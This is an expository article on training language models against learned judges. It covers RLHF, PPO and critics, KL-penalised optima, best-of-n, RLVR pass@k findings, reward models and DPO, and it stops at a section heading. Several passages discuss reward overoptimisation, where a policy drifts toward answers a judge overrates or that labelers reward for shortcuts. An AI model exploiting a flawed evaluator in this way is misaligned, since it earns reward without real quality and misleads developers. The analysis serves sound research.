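# Generator, evaluator and policy: training generative models against a learned judge

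## The three roles and the standard training pipeline

Developers often use two stages to train systems that write text, draw images or propose molecules. A neural network first learns to imitate a large body of existing examples, then learns to produce outputs that score well on some measure of quality. Nobody can write a formula for many of the qualities people want, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the faithfulness of a summary, so developers train another network to supply the score. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. In RLHF, the scoring network learns from people's choices between alternative outputs.

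Training a generative model against a score involves three roles. The *generator* is the model that provides the initial output distribution, before any optimisation against the score. An output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to everything it could produce for a given input, and sampling means drawing an output according to those probabilities. The *evaluator* scores outputs. It can be a person, a program that runs code against tests, or a trained model, which is called a *judge*. The most common kind of judge is the reward model of RLHF, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The *policy* is the model whose weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) change so that its outputs score higher. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function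 from states to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response or, in finer-grained treatments, the next token (a word or a fragment of one).

One network can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a language model can write an answer and then grade it under a different prompt. A role can also pass from one holder to another. Human labelers are the evaluator while they compare outputs, and the reward model replaces them afterwards. If a developer starts a new round of training from a finished policy, that policy becomes the new round's generator.

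The engineering literature uses "generator" more loosely. In papers on training infrastructure, it can mean the sampling server, the machines that run the latest copy of the policy to produce outputs while other machines update the weights. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the policy itself. Both uses refer to a model already being trained against the score, whereas the generator in the strict sense is the model before that training.

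### RLHF step by step

The pipeline begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. In an example from Lambert, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

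In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to learn by next-token prediction, but now on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the system that set the standard recipe. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the generator in all later stages.

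Next, people compare the model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts and asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Most of the responses came from the supervised models, and some came from policies that had already been optimised. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data used in the next step contained a good deal of human disagreement.

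To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, and train the model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. In the basic recipe, the reward model's weights then stay fixed.

The last step is reinforcement learning. Developers copy the fine-tuned model, and this copy is the policy. It produces responses to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The original fine-tuned model stays in memory with its weights frozen. Its output probabilities are the *reference distribution*, which developers use to measure how far the policy has moved.

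The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. To calculate it, one takes each output the policy produces, divides its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, takes the logarithm, and averages over many outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy dropped half of the reference's probability mass and kept the relative odds within the other half, every remaining output would become twice as probable, and the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) held a small model at a target of 8 nats in one test. That corresponds to outputs roughly 3,000 times as probable as under the reference, or a factor of about 1.4 per token if spread evenly over the 24 tokens of each output.

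The quantity that the policy maximises combines the score and the distance:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference. $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference (0.02 for InstructGPT). The second term, averaged over the policy's outputs, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Implementations usually add the score at the end of the response and spread the penalty across its tokens, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

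Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style.

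Some judges are more closely related to the policy than others. Ziegler and colleagues started both models from the same pretrained GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues started both from a supervised summarisation model that also supplied the first samples for comparison. In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, the reward model starts from the supervised model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". The other starting points gave similar results. The same judge trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the largest about 30 times its own size. DeepMind used 70-billion-parameter models for both roles, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*.

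A judge is also useful without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n*, the developer samples n outputs from the generator and keeps the one the judge scores highest. No weights change, so there is a generator and an evaluator but no policy. Each use takes more compute, since the system must generate n responses to deliver one.

### PPO and the critic

All three of the early language-model studies above used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that limits how far the policy can shift in a single update. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four networks in memory at once when PPO trains a language model. Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams used these four:

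| Network | Job | Starting weights | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Produces the responses and learns from their scores | Fine-tuned model | Change |
| Reference | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | The same fine-tuned model | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses (the evaluator) | A language model with a one-number output, trained on comparisons | Frozen |
| Critic | Predicts the score still to come | Reward model | Change |

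During this stage, the policy writes a response, and the reference only computes the probability it assigns to the same tokens. At each token, the critic, also called the value function, takes in the unfinished response and predicts the total reward that the policy will go on to collect. The *advantage* is the reward the policy collects minus the critic's prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

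The critic predicts how well the current policy tends to do from a given point. It is easy to confuse with the evaluator because it also turns text into a number and starts as a copy of the reward model. But only the evaluator decides what a response scores. Suppose it gives a response 2.5. Training makes that response less likely if the policy usually scores 3 on the prompt, and more likely if the prompt is hard and the policy usually scores 1.

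The critic serves as a baseline when computing the policy's updates. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), where the evaluator was a model that checks whether a summary follows from its source text, states the standard result that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the policy gradient (the average direction of the update) unchanged. The baseline reduces the noise in the updates. Practical versions of PPO also let the critic's predictions replace part of the observed reward, which Ahmadian and colleagues note can bias the update. Even then, a bad critic gives a bad estimate of the judge's scores and does not introduce a separate standard. The critic depends on the judge and not the other way round, which is presumably why the experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning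 from Human Feedback* (2025) reset the critic's parameters whenever they changed the reward model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the policy without a critic. The policy produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the group's scores. The group's average serves as the baseline that PPO gets from the critic, so the fourth network isn't needed.

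Ahmadian and colleagues tested a closely related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response with the average score of the others in its group. It beat PPO across all their datasets and models. They argue that a pretrained and fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so the large swings that critics are meant to reduce are rare. The method removes the critic but keeps the evaluator, which clearly shows that the two do different jobs.

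### Where the pipeline came from

Learning a reward from human judgments is older than large language models. Lambert treats 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference for the modern form. People compared short clips of agents playing Atari games. A reward predictor learned from these comparisons, and the agents learned to maximise the predicted reward while the predictor kept training. The agents learned from scratch, so there was no generator in the sense used for language models, meaning an already competent model to start from or stay close to.

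In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2 and used 5,000 human comparisons to train a policy whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. For summarisation they used 60,000 comparisons, but the policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The team suspected that labellers were rewarding copying because it made accuracy quick to check. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues supervised labellers more closely and used larger models. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions, and their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

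In a separate line of work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) separates the three roles further. It describes ReQueST, a method for agents that must learn which situations are dangerous without first entering them. ReQueST starts with a generative model of starting situations and a model of how the environment responds to actions, both trained on existing data such as random or safe behaviour. It uses these models to synthesise imaginary episodes, and a user labels each step with a reward. Some episodes are designed to maximise disagreement among several reward models. Others maximise predicted reward, to expose situations whose reward the model overestimates, and still others minimise predicted reward or seek novelty. The agent acts in the real environment only once the user is satisfied with the reward model, and it plans its actions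 to score well under that model.

In a navigation task with a trap that the training runs never came near, the ReQueST agent learned to avoid the trap completely, while agents from the comparison methods crashed in most runs. The users were simulated and the environments simple, and Leike and Reddy acknowledge that the generative and dynamics models can be hard to obtain for more complex visual settings. ReQueST's generative model supplies only the material for the user's questions, and the agent does not start from its weights, whereas in RLHF the fine-tuned language model supplies the samples for comparison, the policy's starting weights and the reference distribution.

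Current pipelines keep the roles but fill them differently. Lambert describes a shift towards verifiable rewards, where a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code takes the evaluator's place on tasks that allow it. Lambert also describes a newer practice of training several specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then merging their skills into one model, though this is far from universal.

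## How the generator starts and limits the policy

In InstructGPT, one fine-tuned model supplied the policy's starting weights, generated most of the responses that labelers compared, and stayed in memory as the reference distribution. These three roles affect the policy in different ways, and a developer can assign them to different models or drop one.

### Starting weights, samples and guidance

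The policy starts with the generator's weights, so at the first update it samples exactly as the generator would. PPO and GRPO learn from the policy's own samples, so an output has to be sampled before training can directly reinforce it. Suppose the only correct answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million, and training samples eight responses to that prompt on each of 20 passes through the data. The chance of sampling the answer at least once is about 1 in 6,000, unless training on other prompts makes it more likely first.

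The policy still depends on the generator when developers remove the KL penalty, as several recent studies of mathematical reasoning do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, removed the penalty when they compared six training algorithms so that it would not constrain learning. Their policies were no longer penalized for moving away from the generator, but they still started from it.

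The generator also affects the judge, because labelers can only compare the responses they are shown, and most of those come from the generator. A response with a 1% chance of being sampled appears among four draws about 4% of the time, and among nine draws about 9% of the time. The judge's training data therefore contain little about rare responses, although optimisation may later make those responses common. If a program checks the answers, there are no comparisons to collect, so the generator doesn't have this effect.

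In a fourth, less common use, a guide model writes part of a response and the policy writes the rest. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, PPO++. The guide writes a response, the algorithm picks a point in it, and the policy continues from there and receives the score. This gives the policy practice continuing partial answers that it would rarely reach alone. With a set probability, the algorithm uses the policy's own opening instead, as ordinary PPO does.

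In another method, AggreVaTeD, the policy begins the text and the guide completes it. The critic learns to predict the score the guide would get by continuing from each point, and training favours tokens from which the guide does well. The aim is a policy at least as good as the guide. Chang and colleagues also combine AggreVaTeD with PPO++, running AggreVaTeD first.

The guide can be any model that accepts queries, or a human expert. In Chang and colleagues' main experiments, it was the same supervised model that the policy started from, so neither their method nor PPO had extra information. They report better results than PPO on the optimised score, fluency and word overlap with reference texts, on tasks that included summarisation and writing a sentence around given words. Ordinary PPO evidently doesn't use everything the generator can contribute.

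### The optimum of the penalised objective

The effect of the reference distribution can be worked out exactly. RLHF trains the policy to maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

To find the distribution that maximises this, multiply the generator's probability for each response by exp(score/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

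$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof is short. Rearranging the definition of $\pi^*$ gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. After substituting this into $J$, the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

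The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is greatest when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

Two responses with equal scores therefore keep the relative odds they had under the generator. If a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy multiplies the generator's odds of answering correctly by $e^{1/\beta}$ but leaves the relative probabilities of the correct solutions unchanged.

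Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The generator's distribution is the prior, exp(score/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training fits a network to that posterior as closely as it can, which statisticians call variational inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β in the same terms, explaining that the score changes the prior only modestly when the penalty is strong.

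On this reading, the penalty would be needed even with a perfect judge. Without it, the policy with the highest expected score puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is undesirable even if that response really is the best, because people usually want a language model to produce varied text. They add that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty.

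The Bayesian reading separates two kinds of failure, one in which the scores define the wrong target and one in which training fails to reach the target they define. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. For example, it does not explain why the expected score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

### A worked example

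Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D. D is a bad answer that the judge overrates. The table gives each answer's probability under the generator, the optimum at two values of β, and best-of-16.

| | Judge's score | Generator | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 1 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 41.1% | 16.8% | 0.03% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 33.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| C | 2 | 9% | 16.7% | 18.7% | 66.6% |
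| D (overrated) | 5 | 1% | 8.3% | 41.6% | 14.9% |
| Average score | | 0.53 | 1.09 | 2.68 | 2.26 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

At β = 1, D's weight is 0.01 × e^5, or about 1.48. The four weights total 3.56, so D's share is about 42%. At β = 2, D's weight is 0.01 × e^2.5, or about 0.12, and the total is 1.46, so its share is about 8%. D, the overrated answer, loses so much of its share because doubling β halves every exponent.

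The penalty limits how fast a rare answer's probability can grow, whether or not the answer deserves its score. Experiments are needed to determine whether this prevents overoptimisation in real training.

If the generator gave a fifth answer probability zero, its probability would stay at zero no matter how high it scored, because the optimum only multiplies the generator's probabilities. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so exact zeros arise mainly when the sampling procedure discards the least likely tokens. The more important question in practice is how small a probability can be before training misses the answer.

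The optimal policy can also be very different from the generator. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, at which a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds over another by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. In the example, D would get practically all the probability. Real training stops after a limited number of updates and can end well short of the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to which way training pushes the policy than to where a particular run ends.

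### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n also shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. The chance that it returns a given answer is the chance that all n draws score no higher than that answer, minus the chance that they all score lower. For D this is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. For C it is 0.99¹⁶ − 0.90¹⁶, or about 67%.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the judge's scores. If the judge gave D a score of 50, best-of-16 would still return it 15% of the time, while the optimum at β = 1 would return it almost every time. In the example, best-of-16 moves further from the generator than the β = 1 optimum does, but it picks D, the overrated answer, much less often. More draws would weaken this protection, and best-of-100 would return D about 63% of the time.

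Researchers often compare methods by the score they reach at a given KL divergence, and for best-of-n they use a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from replacing each output by its rank in the judge's ordering, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A single draw from the generator then has a uniformly distributed rank $u$, and the best of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best draws gives the formula. At n = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

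The formula is exact if outputs vary continuously, so that no output comes up twice and no two scores tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound when the set of outputs is finite. The true divergence in the worked example is 1.64 nats. The gap can be much larger with two equally likely outputs, because the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

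Beirami and colleagues also show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For n = 16, the gap is therefore below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long free-form responses will often meet that condition, but short answers and multiple-choice letters won't.

The formula also shows that best-of-n moves slowly away from the generator as n grows. It would have to draw about 8,000 responses to every prompt to reach the 8 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held one of their policies. A trained policy requires the computation for moving that far only once, during training.

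### What the generator's coverage costs

Coverage is the extent to which the generator already gives reasonable probability to good outputs. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the generator. In the worked example at β = 1, the coefficient is about 42, because D's probability rises from 1% to 42%. If the optimal policy often produces responses that the generator almost never produces, the coefficient is very large.

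Foster and colleagues prove that training must draw at least a certain number of samples, roughly the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible score. This bound applies even to algorithms that can sample from any policy in the class under study as well as from the generator.

The number of scores an algorithm needs from the evaluator is separate from the amount of computation it needs. An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can need a number of scores that does not grow with the coefficient, but nobody knows how to run the existing methods of this kind efficiently. Simple online training doesn't explore in this way, so poor coverage can increase both the computation and the number of scores it needs. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and whose computation stays manageable when coverage is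 good.

These theorems concern a simplified class of policies, which includes language models with every layer frozen except the last. They don't give usable numbers for a full network, but they suggest that a weak generator is an obstacle mainly because of computation. Its distribution may contain good responses, but finding them may take more samples than is practical.

### Does optimisation add abilities?

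If optimisation only reweights what the generator can already produce, a trained policy should solve few problems that the generator could not solve given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 92% over 256 attempts, so pass@256 can include problems that the generator would nearly always fail in a single attempt.

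In these experiments, the generator is usually called the base model, and the evaluator is usually a program that checks the answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It largely prevents overrated answers like D, although a wrong argument can still lead to the right number.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. When the team trained a model itself, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

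Lucky guesses could have produced this pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The code results show the same pattern, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

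Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, with less evidence, that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models' distributions. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that check covered only two problems.

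The team also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system. The trained model beat its base model at every k. Unlike RLVR, this training used material from outside the base model's own samples.

Sampling also helps explain how training can lose solutions. The optimum derived above would make every correct answer with non-zero probability more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that the observed losses must therefore come from training on small samples. Suppose D in the worked example were the only correct answer, with its probability still 1%. A group of eight draws would miss it 92% of the time. When all eight answers fail, every GRPO advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Meanwhile, training on other prompts changes the shared weights and can shift probability toward the policy's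 common answers, so D may disappear before training has ever rewarded it.

To test this account, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a different rule for risky prompts. If eight draws from the frozen base model contained no correct answer, the training step only held the policy close to the reference on that prompt. Other prompts received ordinary GRPO. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reached a related method from another direction. They argue that once a problem has produced even one success in eight draws, its contribution to pass@256 is close to its maximum, and further updates mostly concentrate probability on fewer solutions. Their method drops most such updates. Both changes improved results over many attempts:

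| Test | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| | GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| | GRPO with anchored prompts | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| | GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| | Updates mainly on unsolved problems | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Neither set of results is conclusive. On Omni-MATH, plain GRPO loses 0.8 points overall, about as much as results vary between training runs. Zhou reports a 39-point drop on problems the base model rarely solves, but the supporting counts are hard to reconcile, because an appendix lists about 201 lost problems overall and 654 in that subset alone. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain in the lower half of the table amounts to three problems. On Yuan and colleagues' other three benchmarks, their method's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's.

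They also have more direct evidence that training can add to what the base model can do. They identified problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again throughout training. Some became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so some of these changes could be due to luck, which the paper examines in an appendix.

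In a further experiment, the policy was trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Wrong answers scored −1 and the algorithm did not subtract the group's average, so a group of eight failures still produced an update. The update made those wrong answers less likely and all other answers more likely, which can lead the policy to a correct solution it had not yet sampled.

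A general KL penalty is a less dependable way to preserve rare solutions. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. In a single run with a coefficient of 0.035, Zhou saw pass@256 rise from 68.4% to 70.3% and pass@1 fall by about a point. The penalty is an average over the policy's own outputs, so it can do little to restore a rare solution that has stopped appearing in them.

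Others, including ProRL (2025), have replied that RLVR needs longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists longer, carefully controlled training among the more optimistic findings. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Between the 5th and 20th passes through one training set, Yuan and colleagues' standard run gained 0.4 points of pass@1 on two benchmarks and lost 4.6 points of pass@256. A longer run would presumably need new problems or a way to keep its outputs varied.

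Cai and colleagues instead add a small amount of outside help. In each of three rounds, they find problems at the limit of what the model can solve, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then run ordinary GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model. It doesn't show that optimising against a score would have found the missing solutions without the teacher.

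Concentration itself can also produce new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution succeeds only if every step does. If a solution has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it succeeds about once in 13. No single step is new, but a problem that the base model would almost never solve in 256 attempts has become easy to solve. The formula for the optimum leaves out this transfer between problems because it treats each prompt separately.

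Evidence from inside the models is still limited. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed the final output distribution but left the internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors largely unchanged. This supports the view, at least for arithmetic, that training sharpens abilities the model already has.

The experiments suggest that standard RLVR, with small groups of samples and a fixed set of problems, mostly concentrates abilities that the base model already has. They don't support the claim that the base model sets a strict limit. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to much larger training runs. The conclusion also depends on what counts as an ability. A solution that the generator writes once in 70,000 attempts is in its distribution, but someone who samples only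 a few hundred attempts probably won't see it.

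## What a learned judge measures

When no program can check the policy's outputs, developers usually train a judge on people's choices. The meaning of the score depends on how the developers build the judge.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

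$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that people will choose A about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

For each comparison, let $y^+$ be the response the labeler chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. Training minimises the average of

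$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Choosing B, which the model gave a low probability, also changes the scores more.

The difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler would choose the first response over the second. A one-point difference is a fairly mild preference, about 73% to 27%. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself and doesn't show that a response is correct, or even good.

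The model also assumes that all labelers share one scale. Suppose three labelers rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score, which hides the disagreement. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that differences of opinion among labelers often produce such cycles.

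A judge also learns the labelers' shortcuts, such as the preference for copied sentences that Ziegler's team suspected.

### Kinds of judge

A scalar reward model returns only a number, while a *generative judge* writes text before it gives a verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two responses by naming criteria, applying them, and ending with "A" or "B". Developers usually train such a judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. During that training, the judge is itself a policy and the human labels serve as the evaluator.

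Rewarding a judge for the right verdict gives it little guidance on which criteria to use. This matters less in mathematics, where correctness is the obvious criterion, than in open conversation, where the choice of criteria can decide the verdict. Hong and colleagues therefore use the short reasons that annotators wrote alongside their labels. They give the reason to a copy of the model as extra input, then train the judge, which does not see the reason, to match the copy's token probabilities. In one example, an annotator had written that a response "correctly includes" something, and the copy assigned a 97% probability to "Correctness" as the next criterion. The resulting judges beat judges trained by reinforcement learning by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories. On objective categories, the judges trained by reinforcement learning remained competitive.

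A *rubric-based judge* works from criteria that somebody has written in advance. In Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion has a weight, the judge awards up to that many points for it, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad 0\le s_j\le w_j$$

If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that earns 5, 1.5 and 0 has 6.5 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.65. Averaging over criteria reduces random scoring errors if they are independent, but it does not remove an error that affects every criterion.

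Bhattarai and colleagues generated about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. Their frozen judge could read the source passage, while the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had to answer without it. The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks from outside the document collection. Those improvements are better evidence of a real gain because the benchmarks don't depend on the rubrics.

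| Evaluator | What it returns | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | A choice, ranking or mark | The rater's knowledge, time and taste |
| Scalar reward model | A number | Patterns in earlier human choices |
| Generative judge | Written reasons and a verdict | Which criteria the model picks and how well it applies them |
| Rubric-based judge | Points for each criterion | The written criteria and how well the model applies them |
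| Rule-based checker | Usually pass or fail | The rule and the tests or answer key behind it |

A human rater can look something up, notice that a question makes no sense, or change their mind, whereas a frozen judge applies what it learned from past judgments to responses that no rater has examined. A rule-based checker doesn't estimate anyone's opinion, but it measures only what its rule covers, so a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

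*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a proper verifier: whether it accepts an answer tracks whether the answer is true, checking an answer takes much less work than producing one, and a policy trained against it can't systematically earn reward for false claims. Only formal systems such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game qualify. Human raters and learned judges fail the last condition once optimisation is strong enough.

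A judge can be inaccurate without causing overoptimisation. In the same paper's simulation of best-of-n, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality achieved about half the gain of a perfect one, even with 4,096 draws. Random errors only reduce the gain. Overoptimisation arises when the policy finds outputs that the judge systematically overrates, which can make the gold score fall.

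### The judge inside a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate judge. It starts from the optimal-policy formula, rearranged to give the score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. DPO then puts the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$:

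$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Every policy therefore implies a judge that scores a response by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference. In the earlier worked example, the optimum at β = 1 raised D from 1% to 41.6% and cut A from 60% to 16.8%. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 3.73 for D and −1.27 for A. These differ by 5, which is the gap between the judge's scores for D and A.

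DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but its basic form learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. If the policy starts to write responses unlike any in that set, nothing scores them. With an explicit judge, a developer can score as many new samples as they want, pick the best of n samples, or train several policies. The implied judge can rank responses too, but training it to score a response higher also makes the policy more likely to write that response, so a developer can't adjust the judge and the policy separately.

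### The case for a separate judge

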